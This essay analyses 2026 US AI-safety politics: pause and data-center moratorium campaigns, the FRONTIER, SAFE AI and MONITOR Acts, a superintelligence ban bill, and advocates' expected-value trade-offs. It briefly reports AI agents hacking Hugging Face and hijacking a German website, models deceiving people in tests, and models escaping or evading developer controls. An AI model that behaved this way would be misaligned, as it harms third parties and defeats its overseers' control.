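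Opponents had begun to address one group's complaint separately. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that several technology companies promised President Trump that month to build or buy their own power and pay for the upgrades their data centers required. If Congress made that promise enforceable, many people who had joined over energy bills could leave the coalition satisfied, even though no AI model would be any safer. By June, Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026) counted more than a dozen new bills in three months to study or restrict data centers, several of which aimed to protect consumers from rising energy costs.

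The sponsors' publicity also shifted slightly. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) listed "the future of humanity" among the things that unsafe AI products threaten. In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) used almost the same sentence but ended it with "long-term economic and social stability." The House bill kept the original phrase, and Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm," so the change may mean little. But in *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (Office of Rep. André Carson, 2026), cosponsor André Carson of Indiana explained his support in terms of household costs and jobs. Leicht had predicted that politicians who borrowed from the movement would leave out extinction.

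### Why a bad pause might come first

In *We’re Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky described several partial pauses that he feared a campaign for a global pause might produce:

- Some countries stop and others do not, so researchers move.
- Governments ban large training runs but let companies keep improving algorithms and building up hardware. When the ban ends or somebody finds a way around it, AI advances much faster than it would have otherwise.
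- The law has so many loopholes that only conscientious developers obey it, and the reckless ones take the lead.
- The law restricts the wrong thing, such as the release of models and not their training.

He would probably have welcomed a partial pause in the form of an American law against training runs beyond the state of the art, provided the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement and no progress abroad. He thought such a law would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He opposed a pause that rested on executive orders the next president would probably overturn. He had little confidence in either judgment.

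The data-center bill falls between his two examples. It would be a statute, and unlike a ban on training runs alone, it would restrain the growth of hardware. But algorithms would keep improving. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, existing data centers could in two years train a model that would take nine times as many chips today.

Leicht is more pessimistic than Karnofsky because he considers who would write the law. People worried about jobs or the environment have bigger lobbies than people worried about extinction, so he expects the safety advocates to lose whenever the coalition has to make a trade-off. The halt might pass without the export ban, or it might slow the release of new models while companies kept developing them internally. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a national halt could be ready years before a treaty. Leicht therefore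 expects them to pass the halt, campaign on it and promise to deal with other countries later. Chips, money and researchers would then gather abroad, possibly under a government that voters cannot influence, even if only one country refused to join the treaty.

Economists know this kind of problem from the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They showed that when the best outcome requires several conditions and one can't be met, meeting all the others may make things worse. For example, the ideal policy for a monopoly that pollutes is to tax the pollution and break up the monopoly. If the government can't impose the tax, breaking up the monopoly may do harm, because competition lowers the price, people buy more and the factories pollute more. A pause that works may likewise need a halt in America, a halt elsewhere and inspections to check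 both. Without the halt elsewhere, the American one would not necessarily help. Leicht calls this part of his essay "Second Best Is Worst," but the theory implies only that a partial pause could be worse than none.

Whether it would be worse depends largely on how a national halt affects the chances of a treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if development continues, 4% under a worldwide pause, and 14% if America stops alone and others take over. If a worldwide pause has no chance of happening otherwise, an American halt must have more than a 40% chance of bringing one about to reduce the overall risk. If the risk when America stops alone is 11% instead of 14%, the required chance falls to about 14%.

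Karnofsky's point about the signal is a reason to think the chance could be fairly high. The export ban is another, because a country that wanted American chips could get them by adopting comparable laws. Leicht answers that supply chains would move over time and that the ban does nothing about chips already abroad. He also thinks the United States no longer has enough influence over its allies or China to get a treaty quickly. Karnofsky and Leicht were judging different laws, though, and Karnofsky wrote in 2023, when more governments might have followed an American lead.

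Katja Grace responds more generally to fears about badly designed rules by arguing that too little regulation of AI would do far more harm than too much. This is a good answer to the worry that a halt would cover too much or last too long, but it works less well against Leicht's fear that a national halt would leave the world with less control over AI than before, which by Grace's own reasoning would be the worse mistake.

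Despite his warning, Leicht thinks the coalition is unlikely to succeed. He points out that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as caps on credit card interest, went nowhere, and writes that "clown cars rarely fit 60 U.S. Senators." He thinks a pause could pass only if almost every group hostile to AI came together, perhaps after some upheaval. If he is right, the bad pause is a small risk for now, and the alliance is more likely to hurt safety groups by taking up their time.

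### The dispute over "neo-luddites"

Safety advocates argued about such alliances before anyone proposed a data-center bill. Some people on the forum LessWrong used "neo-luddites" for artists and others who opposed AI because it threatened their work. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. When digital artists protested against AI-generated images on the website ArtStation, a few of the forum's users wanted to help them to slow AI down. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* argued against this.

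The post's author did not mind agreeing with the artists that AI should slow down, but objected to helping them pass their own policies. AI development depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and blocking one of these changes what kind of AI people build. If Congress let companies train only on works in the public domain, for example, the resulting AI might resemble a person from 95 years ago. Researchers might also lose data they needed to make AI safe, and the law could be hard to replace with a better one. Like Trevor Levin, the author made an exception for people who thought time was short, in this case less than five years. For them, helping "vaguely friendly groups" pass poor rules would be "desperate, but sensible."

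Several readers replied that nobody had proposed adopting the artists' whole program. Many artists only wanted to be asked first or paid, not to ban training on copyrighted work. Another reader argued that almost any rule that makes AI less profitable slows down the companies building dangerous systems. On this view, someone who opposes a rule because it would inconvenience safety researchers has to show that it would inconvenience them more than everyone else.

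One reader judged each of the artists' likely demands separately, and concluded that compulsory labels on AI-generated content would be slightly good for safety, while the effect of other demands was unclear. That seems more useful than accepting or rejecting the alliance as a whole, because groups can campaign together for labels and still disagree about copyright.

Another reader doubted that people worried about extinction had the choice the post described. They "can't choose what type of regulations are adopted," this reader wrote, and would be lucky to have any say among larger groups with other aims. If so, a group that turns down imperfect allies gets no law, or one that others have written without it, rather than a better one. The defeat of Cruz's ban supports this view. Safety groups won alongside much stronger ones, and LawAI's analysis shows that a small group with the right expertise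 can matter a great deal in such a coalition. But the analysis mattered because Blackburn cared about children and artists, and it would probably not have moved her if the flaw had concerned only extreme risks.

### A broader alliance or a different one

The state safety laws show that a group worried about extinction can also find allies by asking for less. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audit law, but they would be very unlikely to support a ban on new data centers, which they need. Asking for an audit instead of a halt would lose other allies, such as Food & Water Watch, which has no obvious interest in whether an auditor checks a developer's safety framework.

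By most measures, the audit law still has the broader coalition. The AI Policy Institute's poll found that more voters want safety standards than a pause. The gap in support is wider among lawmakers, but the pause bill's nine cosponsors in Congress can't fairly be compared with the audit law's nearly unanimous final vote in Illinois, because many members vote for bills they would not sponsor.

But the support for audits may be shallow. In Sabatier's terms, an audit is a detail that people with opposed policy core beliefs can both accept, like the limit on building on Tahoe's steep slopes. A company that accepts audits so that it can keep building has given no sign that it would help with anything stricter. A lawmaker who votes against an audit law also has little reason to expect an angry crowd at the next town meeting, though data centers do draw such crowds. By March 2026 more than 100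 communities had enacted their own data center moratoriums, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

Even that anger had produced mostly mild laws. About a dozen states were considering construction bans that spring, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Morgan Scarboro of MultiState, a government relations firm, said the bills making progress were generally modest and meant to help states gather information. A safety group that joins a campaign for a halt could therefore end up with a mild law about water and electricity instead of the one about dangerous models it might have had. Before joining, it could ask its allies whether they would still insist on government review of new models once the companies had agreed to pay for their own power.

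## What happened to milder bills in Congress as calls for a pause grew

The US Congress of 2026 offers a rough test of these arguments, because the two sides would expect different outcomes for the milder bills. In March, Bernie Sanders and his allies proposed halting data centers, and in September they proposed banning superintelligence. Meanwhile, other members worked on milder bills about audits and safety plans.

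If Holly Elmore is right, we would expect the milder bills to have gained sponsors and become stricter as calls for a pause grew, and moderates to have offered them as the sensible alternative to a ban. If Trevor Levin and Anton Leicht are right, we would expect sponsors to have dropped out or weakened their bills, and moderates to have focused on condemning the ban. If the ban made little difference, the milder bills should have changed in response to news about AI, with no distinct shift after Sanders announced the ban.

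A bill may become stricter because its most cautious sponsors have left, so a stricter text is good news for its advocates only if the bill still has enough votes to pass.

### A weak draft gets stronger

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. She wrote that she was moved to act by the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is skilled at cyberattacks. They published their draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

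Some of the loudest opposition came from Trahan's own party. A House Democratic commission on AI, co-led by Ted Lieu of California, said the same day that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment," according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The union federation AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation all objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favored preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill, not to Obernolte. Trahan told reporters she was open to changes and that "something needs to happen this year," according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

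Lieu's commission thus rejected a milder bill for being too weak, three months before anyone in Congress proposed to ban superintelligence. Democrats were already introducing more AI bills under pressure from voters, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026). That week's radical idea was Sanders's plan for the federal government to take half of each major AI company, and President Trump had shown interest in something similar. By June, though, Sanders had already called for a halt, in the data-center bill he announced in March.

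On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a reworked part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill had three sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors had narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covers and strengthened the audits. They had also closed a gap that would have exempted a rich laboratory with no revenue, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

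Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now called the bill the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Leicht, who had warned in March that demands for a moratorium would push moderates the wrong way, thought the bill was "actually worth going for," according to the same office's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. That document collects praise for the bill and leaves out its opponents, but several of the people it quotes had criticized the June draft, and some still wanted changes.

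According to Trahan, the bill improved because its sponsors spent seven weeks answering critics, mainly about preemption. Recent news also helped. One supporter cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Trahan urged Congress to act "before the next major incident." Neither she nor the supporters her office quoted mentioned a pause. This is the best-documented case of a milder bill being strengthened in 2026. It came from bargaining with groups that wanted better rules, six weeks before Sanders announced the ban.

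### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The FRONTIER Act then stalled. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the same six sponsors and showed the bill waiting in committee. Reports of further incidents continued, including one in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) noted that the Senate was on its summer recess until September 14.

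Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their ban on September 3. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Within ten days, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace.

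Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published the bill on September 23. Their summary, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describe these main terms:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
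- Nobody may build systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.
- Development of advanced AI stops until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. The department's secretary decides what counts as advanced and can change the definition as the technology improves.
- After that, developers submit their plans before they start work and need approval before they release a model to the public.
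- People who break the law face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty."
- The United States seeks international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, supported by export controls.

This is a "regulatory" pause in the sense used in the 2023 debate. Once the department had its rules, the pause would end and leave a licensing system under a permanent ban. The sponsors were therefore proposing a pause, licensing and a ban together, though advocates usually present them as rivals. A lawmaker who disliked the ban could still borrow the licensing system from the proposal.

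The precursor list is harder to defend as drafted, because today's models can already deceive people in tests and a strict reading could cover products that millions of people use. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for pushing Congress to act, but that "a more measured approach is necessary." The bill's supporters also had critics on the left. Eight days earlier, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, had asked why Democrats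 were panicking when they could use existing laws. They suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because the companies were spending money so fast.

Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives wanted Democratic presidential candidates, as well as Congress, to make the ban a priority. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. Leicht had named a fight over AI in a presidential primary as the greatest threat to gradual regulation. The primaries do not begin until 2028, so events in Congress cannot yet show whether he was right about that.

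### Six days later

The White House signed its voluntary accord with six AI companies on September 29. Within ten days it had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and in early December the force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The mildest proposal in the debate became more definite during the autumn, though no law enforces it. The accord came six days after the ban bill, but the timing is not enough to show that the bill led to it. The president was dealing with the same incidents and resignations as everyone else, and he had firmly rejected a slowdown.

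The experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suggest that such an accord would calm officials, but the sponsors of AI bills did not seem calmed. When Representative Sara Jacobs of California presented her own bill in November, she said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Members who write AI bills are, however, the least likely to be satisfied by a voluntary promise. The accord could still have calmed their colleagues, who hold most of the votes and never planned to sponsor a bill.

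On the day of the accord, Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna of California planned a narrower ban than Sanders's. Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would forbid AI that improves itself until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for violators.

Other Democrats also published plans before the elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, describe several:

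- Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who was in line to chair the Commerce Committee, proposed "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts.
- Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs described a bill with a federal standards agency and an "emergency switch" to shut down models.
- Trahan published a separate bill on AI companies' legal liability.
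- Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona offered a public jobs program for people who lose work to AI.

Hashim and Irwin give a reason for this activity that is unrelated to the ban. Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing between the election and the new Congress, and they wanted an alternative ready. Beyer and Jacobs disliked the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption, and party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Rivalry over who would write the milder law may have produced more of these bills than demand for a pause did.

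Some Republicans also moved toward regulation. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act in October and supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue." *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators of both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A month later, a bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, perhaps the same one, still seemed far from a deal. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards.

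### Stronger bills after the elections

Democrats won both houses in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona immediately asked the party to put a pause, regulation of the industry and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda "on day one." Lieu complained that Republicans had let the industry "run wild." Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats thought the speed of AI development required action.

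Two milder bills advanced on November 19. Beyer and Jacobs, with Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline of their bill, now called the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine companies that break the rules, and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Trahan released a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act the same day, according to Targeted News Service.

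Senator Adam Schiff of California followed with the MONITOR Act, which would require a license before a company could release an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) considered Schiff's bill and the new draft of the SAFE AI Act the strongest and most comprehensive so far. Both bills and the revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

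| Proposal | Earlier form | Early December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | June draft overriding state laws on AI development for three years | Leaves stronger state laws alone; government can block dangerous models | Stronger |
| SAFE AI Act | Plan by two Democrats, described in October | Discussion draft with a Republican sponsor | More detailed and more bipartisan |
| MONITOR Act | None | License needed before release | New |
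| Thune and Klobuchar's Senate bill | Reported in the autumn | Not among the three bills Hashim and colleagues treat as serious contenders | Apparently stalled |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises in September | December 31 deadline for hiring auditors | More definite, still voluntary |

On strictness, this record fits Elmore's prediction much better than Levin's or Leicht's. There is less evidence on votes. The SAFE AI Act gained a Republican supporter after the ban appeared, the opposite of what guilt by association would predict. However, the July version of the FRONTIER Act was as much Obernolte's as Trahan's, but Trahan announced the November revision as her own. If the bill's Republican sponsors do not accept the changes, it will have become both stronger and harder to pass.

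All of these bills still need Republican support. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted by Hashim and Irwin, wrote that there would be "no compromise" unless Cantwell got serious about preemption. His objection had nothing to do with a pause. The fate of New York's RAISE Act also suggests caution about judging a bill by its early text. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding ones made little progress, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

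The license in Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest thing to a sign that the proposed ban helped a milder bill, because the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also includes approval before release. Schiff could have borrowed the licensing system without the ban. But Hashim and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the MONITOR Act, they think, in effect formalizes what the Trump administration is already doing.

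In November, after the election, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. This resembles Cialdini's door-in-the-face experiment more than most examples in this debate do, because the same person made both the large request and the smaller one. But Casar has not given up the larger ban, and Sanders was still demanding a pause and a ban in December. Khanna had also proposed something close to the narrower ban in September, before there was any concession to make.

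### What moderates said about the ban

Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, drew the clearest contrast with a ban when he, Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were launching a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Whitesides said that people in Washington too often presented the choice as one between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. In a statement that Newsweek quoted, he called that "a false choice" and offered "smart, targeted solutions" instead.

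Both sides could cite this remark as support. Whitesides presents his position as the middle ground, which is how Elmore's side expects a ban to help, but he does so by rejecting the ban, as Leicht expected moderates to do. He also misdescribes the bill, which bans superintelligence, not AI. It matters more whether members who reject a ban go on to support binding rules. Beyer has done so by sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. Whitesides and Moran have so far promised less.

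Steinhauser responded similarly but more warmly, praising the sponsors before asking for something more measured. None of these moderates was as scornful as Mark Warner had been about the data-center moratorium in March, perhaps because the summer's incidents had made ridicule risky. The September bill also did not directly threaten construction jobs or force a vote.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did not contrast their bill with the ban. Beyer explained the bill by citing "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts," and Maloy said companies should show that they had "done their homework." Their silence about a pause is hard to interpret. They may not have considered it, or they may have thought that mentioning it would lose them votes. A sponsor who believed that the ban made the SAFE AI Act look moderate would also have little reason to say so.

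Elissa Slotkin, whose proposals Leicht had thought barely related to a halt, now wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. In Baumgartner and Jones's account of nuclear power, that committee was friendly to the industry. A similar committee for AI would give safety a permanent place in Congress, but could also shelter the industry from critics.

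### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon's work offers an explanation of this year's events that doesn't require a radical flank. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transportation, to learn why officials suddenly take up an idea they have ignored for years.

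Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently:

1. In the problem stream, a disaster, a statistic or a complaint persuades officials that something is wrong.
2. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them.
3. In the political stream, elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups change what politicians are willing to do.

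A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or politics changes. Advocates then hurry to present their existing proposals as a response. Supporters of public transit, for example, promoted much the same proposal first as a cure for traffic jams, then as a way to reduce pollution, and later as an answer to the energy shortage. Windows soon close because attention shifts, nobody can agree on a solution, or officials feel they have already dealt with the problem.

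In 2026, incidents involving rogue AI agents gave Congress a problem to address, and the midterms changed the politics. Proposals were ready at every level of stringency. Trahan presented audits as the answer to the incidents, Jacobs presented emergency powers, and Sanders presented a ban. Each proposal could have gained support without the others. If so, support for milder bills and calls for a pause would have grown together because of the same events, without either causing the other.

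Invented numbers can illustrate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that, in a year with these incidents, milder bills had an 80% chance of becoming as strict as they did if calls for a pause help them, 70% if the calls make no difference and 50% if they hurt. Someone who began by thinking the three views equally likely should now give them probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. In a quiet year, the chances might have been 40%, 20% and 5%, and the same result would have raised the probability of the first view to about 62%. Because the summer's events made this result likely under all three views, it is much weaker evidence about which one is right.

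Kingdon's theory is still compatible with Elmore's. Kingdon thought that advocates spend years "softening up" officials and the public, so that an idea seems familiar by the time a policy window opens. Pause campaigners may have done this since 2023 by making people quicker to see a rogue agent as a warning rather than a software fault. That effect would have built up slowly, so comparing the weeks before and after September 3 could not detect it.

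### Comparisons that could separate the causes

The announcement of the ban, the release of Astra, the news from Germany, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came within ten days. If milder bills gained sponsors in mid-September, a researcher could not tell from the timing which of these events was responsible.

States offer a better comparison, because every state legislature heard about the same incidents but only some had a bill to halt AI or data centers. Suppose that support for audit bills rose by 10 percentage points in states with such a bill and by 7 points elsewhere. The extra 3 points would be a first estimate of what the call for a halt added. That estimate would be too high if worry about AI was already growing faster in those states, so researchers would need to check whether support was rising at the same rate in both groups before the incidents.

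Comparing the parties would test more directly whether the ban hurts milder bills by association. The incidents gave Republicans and Democrats the same reason for concern, but the ban came from the Democrats' progressive wing. If the ban does hurt milder bills, Republicans should have become less willing to join Democrats on AI safety than on other technology bills after September. Maloy, Moran and Guthrie are counterexamples, but three of more than 200 House Republicans are too few to settle the question. It would also help to count moderate Democrats from competitive districts separately, since an advertisement linking them to Sanders could hurt them most.

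Researchers could also compare members of Congress whom pause campaigners visited with similar members they did not visit. Campaigners choose sympathetic offices first, which would make their visits look more effective than they are. Campaigners could avoid this by choosing at random which offices to visit first. Researchers could also use software that finds shared wording to check whether the MONITOR Act's license came from the ban bill, a state law or the administration's own rules.

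Bills that have not passed will expire when the old Congress ends in January, and the count of support will start over. Obernolte, Maloy and every other sponsor will then have to decide whether to sponsor a milder bill again, this time with the ban already proposed.

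## How advocates choose between proposals

When the new Congress meets in January, advocates will have to decide again what to ask for, and they still won't know how large the cross-effects are. But they can work out how large a cross-effect would have to be to change their decision, which is often easier.

### What a campaign is worth

A campaign can change several proposals' chances of passing at once. To find the campaign's expected value, an advocate multiplies each change by that proposal's worth, meaning how much better things would be if it passed than if nothing did, and adds up the results.

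Suppose a milder law, such as an audit law, is worth 10 and a pause is worth 100. A campaign that raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point gains 1% of 100, or 1. Each point it takes off the audit law's chance loses 1% of 10, or 0.1. The campaign is therefore worth running unless it lowers the audit law's chance by more than 10 points, for example from 50% to below 40%.

This compares the pause campaign with doing nothing. The same money might instead raise the audit law's chance of passing by 5 points, a gain of 0.5. The pause campaign is the better choice only if it lowers the audit law's chance by less than 5 points.

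The value of 10 assigned to the law should also reflect how passing it changes the chance of a later pause. If an audit law made a pause 2 points more likely, it would be worth 12. If it made a pause 5 points less likely, it would be worth 5, and at 10 points less likely, nothing. So the more an advocate fears that an audit law would take the place of a pause, the less they would mind if a pause campaign hurt the audit law.

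Nobody can measure a one-point change in the chance of a pause, so the result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. The calculation is most useful for showing which guesses affect the choice. In the first example, two advocates who disagree about whether a pause campaign lowers the audit law's chances by 1 point or 4 would make the same choice, so they don't need to resolve that disagreement.

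### When some pauses would do harm

The example assumes that any pause would be good. Suppose instead that half the pauses that might pass are botched, for instance because they stop careful developers but not reckless ones, and that a botched pause is worth minus 100. A pause is then worth zero on average. Making one more likely gains nothing directly, so the campaign is worth running only if it helps the audit law.

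| Share of pauses that are botched | Average worth of a pause | Effect on the audit law at which a one-point rise in the pause's chance breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10-point fall |
| 25% | 50 | 5-point fall |
| 40% | 20 | 2-point fall |
| 50% | 0 | No change |
| 60% | −20 | 2-point rise |

Anton Leicht's warnings put him near the bottom of this table, while Katja Grace's arguments put her near the top. They could agree completely about how Congress reacts to pause campaigns and still disagree about whether to run one.

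Pause campaigners can also do good by changing what kind of pause is likely to pass. Suppose a pause that works scores 100, a botched one scores −100, and the chance of getting any pause stays at 5%. If better drafting cuts the chance that the pause is botched from 50% to 40%, its expected score rises from 0 to 20. With a 5% chance of a pause, the gain is 1, the same as from a one-point rise in the chance of a pause that was certain to work. A group with some influence over the text may therefore do as much good by insisting on an export ban as by recruiting more marchers. To have that influence, it probably has to be willing to oppose a bad pause bill.

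### How much time is left, and how much risk

Part of a milder law's value comes from the stricter rules that governments might later build on it. Suppose the law is worth 10 points, 6 of them from those later rules, and a pause is worth 100. An advocate who expects the decisive moment in two years should leave out the 6, because the stricter rules would probably come too late. That advocate would then accept a drop of 25 percentage points in the law's chance of adoption in exchange for a rise of one percentage point in the pause's.

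But a pause campaign also needs time. If it works by slowly changing public opinion, perhaps only a fifth of its effect will arrive within two years. The acceptable fall is then 5 points, less than in the original example. Short timelines favor whichever measure can take effect soonest, which may not be the most radical one. For example, someone who expects the decisive models to arrive in 2027 should not count the audits in Illinois's law as a direct benefit, because they begin in 2028.

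A short timeline can also be a reason to build up a regulator at once. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within two years, and that a government cannot acquire the necessary expertise in days or even months. The June draft Bullock discusses, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal testing center. If the consequences could arrive within two years, that money could matter more than a stricter duty that starts later.

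Beliefs about risk change the answer even more. One advocate might put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and think an audit law would lower it by 2 points and a good pause by 20. The pause is then worth ten times as much as the audit law, as in the first example. Another might put the chance at 2% and think audits would lower it by 1 point and a pause by 1.5, but that delaying new medicines and other benefits would be as bad as adding 2 points of risk. For her, even a perfectly drafted pause is worth minus 0.5 points, so she should oppose the pause campaign unless it raises the audit law's chance of passing by more than half a point.

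Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes that the right choices can make the risks from AI "very small," and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

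Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. This plan carries some of the danger of a national halt but limits it by setting the conditions for ending the halt in advance. On the table's scale, a failed pause might be worth minus 20 instead of minus 100, provided politicians were willing to lift a popular pause once it had failed.

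### Two bills that look alike

Giving "the milder law" a single value of 10 hides large differences between bills. The FRONTIER Act and a draft that Anthropic gave to congressional offices in autumn 2026 put similar duties on AI companies but differ greatly in worth.

The FRONTIER Act sets different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance. Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on October 16. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page text never mentions Anthropic and has an empty findings section. But an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

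The draft looks strict in some ways. It would make the largest developers publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay for outside evaluations every 180 days, twice as often as Illinois requires. Rijo notes that the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A court could suspend a dangerous model for an initial 45 days, which none of the state transparency laws allows.

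The critics' objections were mostly to other parts. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, and Bullock had already examined the June text from which the FRONTIER Act came. The main differences are these:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator standards | Evaluators need a license and must meet set standards | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
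| Power to block a model | Unclear in the June text; the November revision lets the government block dangerous models | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| Preemption | The July bill overrides state laws on catastrophic risk; the November revision leaves stronger ones alone | Overrides similar state laws and also stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
| Power to update the rules | The June text let the regulator write detailed rules | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
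| Security and automated research | Weaker, in Hashim's judgment | Good provisions on company security, models that escape, and AI that automates AI research |

### Could the draft make a dangerous model harder to stop?

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can evade its developer's controls. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go through these steps to block it:

1. The evaluator tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
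2. Commerce decides whether the danger is foreseeable, imminent and large enough. It must threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.
3. Commerce takes its own detailed case to a federal court. It cannot simply rely on the evaluator's.
4. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It must also consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

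Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not tell the court to also consider the harm to the public if the model stays available. He concluded that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to block or restrict a frontier model.

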